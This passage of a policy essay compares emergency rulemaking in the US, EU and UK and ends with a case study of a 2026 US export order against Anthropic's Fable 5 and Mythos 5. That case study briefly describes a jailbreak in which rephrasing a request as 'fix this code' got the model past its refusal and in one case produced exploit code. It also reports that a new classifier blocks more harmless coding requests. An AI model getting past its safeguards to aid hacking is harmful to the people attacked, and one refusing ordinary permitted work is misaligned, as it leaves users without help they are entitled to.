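Many lawyers thought the 2026 changes were modest. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that the FDA had kept many existing policies and not made a "fundamental deregulatory shift". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the changes to the decision support guidance incremental. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* said that neither document was a wholesale revision. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) said that the FDA had "somewhat" expanded the range of products that qualify under the wellness document. Roberts and Deoras described the FDA's changes as clarifications.

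Supporters of the new decision support guidance can also describe it as a correction of the 2022 version, which went through the ordinary procedure and was unpopular. Industry strongly opposed the first draft, which the FDA published in December 2017. Companies welcomed the second draft, issued in September 2019, because it might leave fewer of them under regulation, according to Citeline's *Industry Optimistic About Second CDS Draft Guidance*. Critics said the final version, published three years later, departed from the draft on which they had commented, and opponents filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to change its position. Senator Bill Cassidy accused the FDA of having "disregarded" the intent of Congress by extending its authority over this software, as Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Draws More Criticism, This Time From Congress* reported.

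The trade journalist McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance had "set a dismal record for pushback". The FDA issued the 2026 version without a draft, but it did not provoke the same kind of backlash, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. A comment period evidently does not guarantee a text that commenters will accept, particularly if the agency then spends three years rewriting it. The FDA could also say that it had already heard the arguments about decision support software twice, and that another round of comments would have produced the same ones.

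The quiet reception of the FDA's new guidance in 2026 is weak evidence that the guidance is right. Most of the organised critics in 2022 wanted less regulation, and the new guidance reduced it somewhat. Patients are less likely than those critics to keep track of FDA guidance or hire lawyers to comment on it. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought that the FDA had sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, still asked whether it had now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They were concerned about programs that give doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses without having been properly validated.

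Even on the modest reading, the change could still fall under Level 1, which requires only that a change of interpretation be "more than minor" and can include corrections. The treatment of single recommendations probably meets that test, since developers can now sell some programs without the FDA review that the 2022 guidance would have required.

The wellness guidance is a closer case. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA's position in the WHOOP letter was weak, so the agency could say that the guidance only corrected a mistake. But if the guidance explained for the first time how the law applies to wearables that measure blood pressure, it was an initial interpretation and also belonged in Level 1. The stronger argument is therefore that both documents needed either a draft or a stated finding.

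### What the Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside specialists, could have examined the changes. It discussed medical devices that use generative AI in November 2024 and generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the second meeting raised questions about how to distinguish wellness products from both lower-risk devices that the FDA leaves alone and higher-risk devices that it regulates.

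That question is close to the subject of the wellness guidance, which the FDA issued about two months later. But the guidance's new text deals with sensors in wearables, and the Congressional Research Service found that it does not specifically address AI products. The maker of an emotional support chatbot still cannot be sure whether the wellness policy covers the product. The committee's discussion of mental health devices may have informed FDA staff, but it was not a review of the new rules for blood pressure readings.

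It is unclear whether the committee saw either document before January. Faruq and Deoras listed the earlier drafts and final versions of the decision support guidance, and Roberts and Deoras did the same for the wellness guidance. Neither pair mentioned a committee review, though they might have left that out of a presentation for manufacturers. The FDA did not have to consult the committee. The regulation suggests consulting an advisory committee only as an option for a Level 1 draft, and there was no draft in January.

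### Comments since January 2026

Anyone can comment on either document at any time through its docket, the public file in which the FDA collects comments and related documents. The docket is FDA-2017-D-6569 for decision support software and FDA-2014-N-1039 for wellness products. The FDA must review the comments it receives and revise the guidance "when appropriate", but it has no deadline and need not publish a reply. It warns in the wellness guidance that it may not act on comments until it next updates the document, and the previous version had been in place for more than six years.

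The FDA replaced the decision support guidance on 29 January 2026, 23 days after issuing the first version. Faruq and Deoras included the new version in their March history but did not explain why the FDA issued it, so the replacement is not evidence that comments changed the guidance. The slides from the two webinars, on 11 February and 11 March, do not include the number of comments received or any responses to them.

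Comments also have less influence once companies have acted on the guidance. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* noted that both documents took effect as soon as the FDA published them. A company could begin selling a blood pressure wearable the next day and spend heavily on it over the following year. If a doctor then showed that such products mislead patients, the FDA could still change its policy, but doing so would take a product away from people already using it. If the FDA had issued a draft first, it could have considered this evidence before the product went on sale.

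People who believe the FDA broke its own procedure can complain to the supervisor of the staff responsible, then to more senior managers and finally to an ombudsman. Arnold & Porter also raised the possibility of a lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act. The most likely challengers may be companies that paid for FDA clearance of a blood pressure monitor and now face competitors that did not. They would be in a similar position to the engine makers in *Mack Trucks*, who had met a standard that the government then relaxed for a rival. But they would first have to persuade a court that it can review nonbinding guidance.

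## Binding rules that take effect before consultation

Comments that arrive after a binding rule takes effect cannot undo all the harm caused by a mistake in it. Most fast-track procedures for binding rules therefore add a later check, such as a committee vote or an expiry date. These checks vary widely in strength. A US federal rule made this way can stay in force indefinitely if nobody acts, whereas a similar rule in California, New York, the EU or the UK would normally lapse.

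### The US interim final rule

A federal agency that makes an interim final rule goes through four steps.

1. The agency publishes the rule in the Federal Register and gives its reasons for skipping notice and comment.
2. The rule takes effect on publication or on another date the agency chooses.
3. The public comments until a deadline that the agency sets, often 30 or 60 days later.
4. The agency considers the comments and then confirms, changes or withdraws the rule. It has no general deadline for doing so, and the interim rule stays in force in the meantime.

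The agency itself therefore carries out the later review. Scientists can comment like anyone else, but their views carry no special legal weight. If commenters object, the agency can still keep the rule, but it must answer them as usual and may be challenged in court. Congress can also cancel a rule by joint resolution, but this requires either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A president will seldom sign a resolution cancelling a rule that their own administration has just made.

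An agency satisfied with its interim rule has little reason to hurry the fourth step. Companies may spend years complying with a rule the agency called provisional.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, used this procedure in January 2025 for a rule on the worldwide spread of advanced AI. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the bureau's controls on advanced chips and added a new control on model weights. It also set security requirements for storing these chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS relied on the exemption for export controls, so it did not need to show good cause.

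| Date | What happened or was due to happen |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | The Office of the Federal Register posts the text for public inspection |
| 13 January | The rule takes effect |
| 15 January | The rule appears in the Federal Register, and BIS holds an online public briefing |
| 13 May | BIS announces that it will rescind the rule |
| 15 May | Comments close, and exporters must start complying with most of the rule |
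| January 2026 | Exporters must comply with the remaining parts |

The rule was less abrupt than its effective date suggests. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply, and 365 days for a few provisions. The public had about four months to comment, longer than the 75 days the Treasury allowed across two rounds for its investment rule. But comments were due the day compliance began, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), so BIS could not have considered the last comments before exporters had to follow the rule. The BIS briefing in January also came too late to shape the text.

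BIS announced the reversal two days before the comment period ended. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and said it would publish a formal notice of rescission and, later, a replacement.

BIS may have read the comments that arrived early, and large companies including Nvidia and Microsoft had already criticised the rule in public. But when BIS announced the reversal, it gave the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries as its reasons, and cited neither the comments nor any expert committee. The change of administration is a simpler explanation, since the Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office and the Trump administration withdrew it. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that comments submitted after a rule is issued correct its mistakes.

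The way BIS withdrew the rule also left some uncertainty, because an agency cannot repeal a rule by press release. Until BIS published its formal notice, exporters had to rely on its promise not to enforce a rule that was still in force. They had also had four months to prepare for the requirements, and could not recover any money they had spent doing so.

### Emergency regulations in California and New York

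US states have their own procedures for urgent rules. California's Government Code keeps a short comment period before an urgent rule takes effect.

1. The agency finds that the situation calls for immediate action to avoid serious harm to public peace, health, safety or general welfare.
2. At least five working days before filing the regulation, it sends the text to people who have asked for such notices. It can skip this step if the harm is so immediate that even a short delay would be against the public interest.
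3. It files the regulation with the Office of Administrative Law, the state body that checks regulations. The public normally has five calendar days to comment, and the Office has ten calendar days to approve or reject the text.
4. Once approved, the regulation can remain in force for up to 180 days. The Office can allow two renewals of up to 90 days each if the agency has made substantial progress towards a permanent rule.
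5. The agency has to complete the ordinary procedure, including a full comment period, before this time runs out. Otherwise the regulation lapses.

If the Office objects, the regulation does not take effect. This gives California a stronger early check than the federal procedure does, although the Office's reviewers are government lawyers. They can review the agency's legal authority, the clarity of the text and the evidence for an emergency, but their role does not include judging whether a proposed safety test would detect a dangerous AI model.

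New York's State Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency move faster.

1. The agency finds that it must adopt the rule immediately to preserve public health, safety or general welfare, and that following the ordinary procedure would be contrary to the public interest.
2. It files the rule with the Department of State, and the rule can take effect at once.
3. It publishes a notice in the State Register, New York's official journal, and the public can send comments.
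4. The rule lapses after 90 days at most, unless the agency completes the ordinary procedure or renews the rule for up to 60 days at a time.

In New York, an agency can adopt an emergency rule without approval from an outside reviewer. Comments go to the agency itself, and opponents who are dissatisfied with its response can ask a court to annul the rule. The expiry date limits how long the rule lasts only if the agency does not keep renewing it.

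New York may eventually make emergency rules under its RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state does not appear to have made any yet. It would have trouble justifying one while developers' main duties are still months away, unless it needed to settle a practical matter before those duties begin.

### The EU's immediately applicable implementing acts

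Under Article 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), the EU's urgent procedure has five steps.

1. The Commission checks that the underlying law allows the procedure, and finds imperative grounds of urgency.
2. It adopts the implementing act, which applies immediately.
3. Within 14 days, it submits the act to a committee of member-state representatives. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote.
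4. The committee gives its opinion by a deadline that the chair sets according to the urgency of the matter.
5. The act expires after six months at most, unless the underlying law provides otherwise.

Suppose the Commission adopted an act on 1 March. It would have to send the act to the committee by 15 March. The chair normally gives members at least 14 days before a meeting, so they might first discuss the act on 29 March, four weeks after companies had to start complying. The act would expire around the end of August.

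The effect of an objection depends on which of two voting procedures the underlying law prescribes. Under the examination procedure, which the EU generally uses for measures of broad application, the Commission must repeal the act immediately if the committee gives a negative opinion. A negative opinion requires a qualified majority against the act, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee is too split to give an opinion, the act stays in force until it expires. Under the advisory procedure, the committee can decide by simple majority, but the Commission only has to take "the utmost account" of its view and need not repeal the act.

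The committee's members represent governments. Some may be technical specialists or bring advice from specialists at home, but the regulation does not require either. The European Parliament has no vote.

### The AI Act without an immediate procedure

The AI Act did not originally let the Commission use Article 8, and the amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change this. Article 98 of the AI Act still sends implementing acts to a committee under the examination procedure, so member states vote on them before they apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the agreed text of the amending law, amends Articles 97 and 99 but not Article 98.

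Legislators could have added the missing power in one sentence, as an earlier EU law on making public administrations' computer systems work together did in its article on *Committee procedure*. That sentence requires the Commission to use Article 8 on duly justified imperative grounds of urgency and limits the resulting acts to six months.

The ordinary route can still be fairly quick when governments agree. In duly justified cases, the chair can ask for votes in writing by a short deadline and count silence as agreement. But a single member can normally stop the written procedure, and the chair must then call a meeting. The Commission also needs an implementing power that covers the subject, and the 2026 law removed some of these powers. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the Commission can no longer approve codes of practice by implementing act or impose a standard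 template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. It will issue advisory guidance in place of the template by 2 September 2027.

Delegated acts matter more for AI safety because the Commission can use them to change parts of the AI Act. It can extend the list of high-risk systems and adjust the thresholds for identifying the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission must consult experts designated by the member states before adopting a delegated act. After adopting it, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

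The Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. An objection from either stops the act, so legislators and governments are the final reviewers. The wait can be shortened only if both institutions tell the Commission early that they will not object.

Other EU laws contain an urgency clause for delegated acts. Under one such clause, an act enters into force without delay and applies as long as neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. If either objects, the Commission must repeal the act. The AI Act has no equivalent clause, even after the 2026 amendments.

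There is a good argument for leaving it out. Delegated acts can impose new duties on whole categories of companies, and an institution may find it harder to object once those companies have changed their products. But three months is nearly twice the seven weeks that the median leading model stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index. By the end of that period, a threshold that the Commission thought urgent when it notified the act might miss the models that worried it.

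Without an immediate procedure, the Commission has to choose between weaker and slower measures when a danger affects many providers. It can quickly publish advisory guidance, or ask the Parliament and the Council to waive their objection period. If the problem is limited to one model, it can use its separate powers over that model's provider. A new prohibition requires legislation.

The ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent is an example of the last route. In the recitals to the 2026 law, legislators said that "nudification" apps had created an "urgent need" for a prohibition. The law took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, and the ban applies only from 2 December 2026. Legislators cited urgency to bring the law into force three days after publication instead of the default twenty. This mattered because the law postponed a deadline for high-risk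 systems that was due on 2 August.

### UK instruments made before Parliament votes

Under the UK's "made affirmative" procedure, MPs and members of the House of Lords make the later decision. Time limits vary between the Acts that use the procedure, which include the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984.

1. The minister declares that the matter is urgent and makes the instrument, which can take effect immediately.
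2. The minister lays it before Parliament.
3. Both Houses have 28 days from the date the minister made the instrument to approve it. Days when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued do not count, and nor does any break of more than four days by either House.
4. If either House rejects it, the instrument lapses at the end of that day. If one or both fail to vote in time, it lapses when the period ends.

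Anything done under the instrument before it lapses remains valid. For example, a company that had withdrawn a product to comply would not automatically receive compensation. The instrument can also remain in force for much longer than 28 calendar days. If it is made just before the summer recess, weeks could pass before the count resumes.

Members of Parliament can debate the instrument and take advice from committees or outside experts, but they cannot amend it, only accept or reject it as a whole. A member who supports most of an emergency measure but thinks one technical threshold is wrong must decide whether the error is serious enough to justify rejecting the entire measure.

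### The UK's 2026 powers over AI chatbots

On 2 March 2026, the UK government proposed a power to extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to more AI chatbots without passing a new Act each time. The Act requires certain internet services to protect UK users from illegal content, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. It covers chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with one another. A chatbot that answers only from its underlying model can fall outside the Act, even if its answers contain the same illegal material.

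In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, Yan (2026) linked the proposal to a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. People had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, mainly women and children, without their consent. Ofcom had admitted that limits in the law left it unable to deal with the problem.

Parliament granted the new power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, 58 days after the government proposed the power. Ministers can now amend any provision of the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulation. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explained that they can do so only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", serious crimes that the 2023 Act lists.

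British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. In *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation called the proposed powers "extremely wide", limited only by the two purposes. Yan quoted Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, as saying that the government was in effect introducing a third of the Online Safety Act this way.

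In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the UK government chose the draft affirmative procedure, under which both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft before the regulations can take effect. Members cannot amend the draft, so they have only a yes-or-no vote, as Yan reported. Yan also reported that there would be no discussion of the merits, but members can debate the draft, and the government gave that debate as a reason for choosing the procedure. The government did not claim a right to skip consultation, and said it would make regulations after a period of consultation, if the evidence supported them.

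The government argued for speed because it would otherwise have to wait for "another suitable bill". It also said it could not write the detailed duties into the bill because it did not yet have evidence about which measures worked. Hanson and Levitt (2026) gave the same explanation on behalf of the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. They said regulations would let the government consult fully on new risks and then "move quickly" to deal with them.

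Critics in the House of Lords wanted more immediate duties as well as more scrutiny. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's online safety, said on 18 March that the government's very broad power was "not matched by substance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She objected that chatbots would come under the Act only if a minister later chose to include them. That day the Lords approved her alternative, which would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

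In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers to commit to the equivalent of the "super-affirmative" procedure for significant changes. Under that procedure, a minister shows Parliament a proposal, gives committees time to recommend changes (often 60 days), and considers their recommendations before seeking a final vote. According to Parallel Parliament, Clement-Jones argued that changing core definitions could effectively rewrite the Act's criminal threshold, and that ordinary procedures would not let the Lords scrutinise such changes enough. His proposal would have partly solved the problem of a single vote on an unamendable text, but it would also have added weeks or months.

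The pressure continued in April. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage called in the House of Commons on the 14th for rules to keep harmful AI products off the market from the start, and referred to children who had killed themselves after interacting with chatbots. Two days later in the Lords, a speaker criticised the government's "open-ended Henry VIII power" and said the progress report it had offered by December 2026 would "protect absolutely no one today", according to Parallel Parliament.

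The minister replied that both sides wanted to deal with illegal AI-generated content but disagreed about the most effective and enforceable way to do it. The minister said the government's compromise would keep the rules within one regulatory system and help Parliament scrutinise progress. Kidron still insisted on a vote, according to Parallel Parliament.

Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* later described the outcome differently, saying that the Act created a criminal offence for chatbots as well as the power to make regulations. That is hard to reconcile with the government's opposition in April, and the law firm may have been describing the amendments that the Lords approved in March.

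Both sides had a reasonable point about timing. Duties written directly into the Act could have applied sooner than regulations that still need evidence, consultation and a vote. But a badly designed criminal offence would have been harder to correct, since Parliament would have needed to pass another Act. The government's power makes it easier to correct the rules later, but also easier for a future minister to weaken them, provided the minister can justify the change as reducing harm from AI.

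The power also leaves gaps. Woods told Yan that limiting the new rules to illegal activity would produce "a partial solution", because chatbots can also contribute to addiction and mental health problems. A companion power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 covers some of these gaps. Its *Online safety etc* provisions let ministers require internet services to restrict children's access to protect them from a risk of harm, even if no crime is involved. Neither power's purposes include protecting adults who become dependent on a lawful chatbot.

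Ministers had promised to "act fast … within months", Pinsent Masons reported. The first regulations they have scheduled concern children's use of social media. On 8 September 2026, Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, said these were "on track" to reach Parliament by the end of the year and take effect in spring 2027, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026). They would then take effect about a year after Parliament granted the powers. In July, the government was still considering mandatory chatbot breaks for under-18s and limits on chatbots' mental health advice, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Announces Social Media Curfews And Anti-addiction Controls*.

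## Urgent orders to a single AI developer

A government can order one company to change what it is doing without making a rule for the whole industry. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

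Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or activity. The department fairly regularly sends such letters to US exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It does not publish the letters but often follows them with a public restriction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Lutnick's letter was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models).

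### Three days from release to shutdown

Fortune (2026) reported that in April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions, saying the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange) to block requests that looked like hacking.

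Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. Anthropic shared the White House's report on it with Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. After reading it, she said that Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems, but complied when the testers asked it to "fix this code" and then took some further steps by hand, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

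Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about the research that week. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, and the company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The licence requirement covered every country and every foreign national, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

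He cited a risk that the models would reach the military intelligence services of hostile countries, but gave no facts to support it. He did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's research. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans the order did not restrict. President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

### The return of service and its conditions

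Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, iTnews). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials could vet its users.

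Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

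In the 30 June letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm representing a customer that had sued over the order, objected in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

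In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, dedicated staff for joint research, and computing power for government testing. The order lasted less than three weeks and ended with long-term arrangements for government testing that no US rule required.

### Interim controls and the process they skipped

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of civilian products with military uses. The section requires the Commerce Secretary to control certain "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. He can do this through interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

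However, the provision covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and Congress set out a process for identifying it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

| Step | What section 4817(a) requires | What is publicly known about the June letter |
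|---|---|---|
| Interagency process | The president leads Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies in identifying the technology | No interagency review took place |
| Information | Public and classified information, foreign-investment reviews and advice from Commerce's advisory committees | Kessler referred to a government risk assessment; there is no sign that an advisory committee took part |
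| Likely effects | Foreign development of the technology, the effect of controls on US development, and whether controls would limit its spread | Lutnick gave no such analysis in the letter |
| Public comment | A notice and comment period | None |

Congress had provided a committee that could handle secret evidence, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee. It advises on which technologies to identify, and at least half its members should hold security clearances. A few cleared members could probably have read a short report on one jailbreak within a day or two.

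The wording of the law supports the reading that Commerce must finish a long public process before imposing interim controls by letter, and Commerce has not publicly explained why this reading would be wrong. It can argue that interim controls would be of little use after such a process. But a letter would still save time, because Commerce could then control the technology at once without drafting a separate regulation.

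The other legal ground has no such preliminary process. Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company individually that specific exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. The listed countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS created these controls in January 2021 through an interim final rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*.

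This ground suits an urgent letter better, but it does not easily support a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could reply that a narrower ban would fail because a Chinese agency can secretly use a British or Canadian account. But such an agency could also secretly use an American account, which the order did not restrict.

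### Whether using a model counts as an export

Both legal grounds cover only exports, re-exports and transfers of a controlled item, so Commerce had to treat the use of Fable 5 as one of these. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called a model's weights the cleanest fit for these rules, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers never receive the weights, so a ban limited to weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the problem.

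Commerce could also have treated the models' dangerous answers as exports. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and he did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

To justify cutting off ordinary users, Commerce probably had to treat access to the running model as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some remote access under export controls. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

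Supporters of the order can point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. If distillation transfers enough of a model's abilities, access to the model starts to resemble a technology transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing, noting that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

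Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, said Lutnick had drafted the letter so poorly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. If he was right, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for customers, but few companies would risk that when threatened with prosecution and given ninety minutes to decide.

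### What a court could review

Commerce could skip public comment without good cause because section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts its export-control functions from the rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. The section also exempts them from the act's provisions that let courts set aside arbitrary decisions. According to the National Academies, Congress had already excluded that kind of court review under the Export Administration Act of 1979.

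The comment period in section 4817(a) is part of export law itself, so it still applies despite the exemption, but the exemption makes it hard to enforce. A challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and courts accept such claims only in fairly clear cases. The main dispute would therefore be whether Congress had given Commerce power over access to an AI model, and a judge would spend little time on whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

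Legion LegalTech, a start-up and Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. Legion claimed that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no existing export classification covered access to models hosted in the cloud.

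Legion also raised a free-speech argument. Congress has barred the government from using its emergency sanctions powers to block "informational materials", and Legion said this protected Fable 5. The Harvard essay describes this protection as a limit that export regulations lack. Yet section 4817(b)(4) forbids Commerce to use section 4817(b) against technology described in the same sanctions provision. Legion's argument could therefore have undermined Lutnick's first ground if a court agreed that a model or its answers were informational materials.

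No court ruled on these issues. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If Commerce imposes the licence requirement again, the next challenger will have to start from the beginning.

### The evidence experts saw

At the July hearing, Kessler denied that Commerce had acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to another part of the department and named CAISI.

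CAISI does not appear to have published a finding on the jailbreak. The only public account of its work comes from Anthropic, which said on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane later presented this as an independent result, but cited Anthropic's announcement. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, it is hard to see why Lutnick gave the company ninety minutes. But CAISI may have reached its view later, and strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

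The government had also seen Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. That is one side's account, but if it is accurate, officials changed their minds within three days.

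The administration described a much more serious problem than Anthropic did. Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Rozenshtein recounted that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

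Anthropic responded by giving the task in the Amazon report to eight other models, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. They included its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence would have done little to stop it from using this technique. However, Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. On 12 June, it had also described the flaws as minor and previously known, without mentioning the exploit code.

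More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. They said many of them used other models every day to find security flaws, and the ban took a useful tool away from defenders. Most could probably make that point without having seen the evidence against Fable 5. Moussouris had read the report and described the reported behaviour as "the model working as intended".

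An evaluator with the technique could check the two accounts against each other by trying to get Fable 5 to produce attacks that weaker models cannot. CAISI was well placed to do this and may have done so. A short public summary of the result, leaving out the technique, would have helped outsiders judge whether the order was justified.

### The case for the order and the objections to it

The government had reasons to hurry. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and a jailbreak can spread as soon as someone posts it. A public notice would have shown attackers where to look. Anthropic had also said that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release, so only the safeguards kept the public from using its dangerous abilities. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," wrote the security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI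 models* (Kahn, 2026).

Sacks added that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. If so, a binding order was a natural next step. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and had reviewed a report it believed had led to the order. Both accounts could be true, because a company may refuse to withdraw a product when it thinks the evidence is weak.

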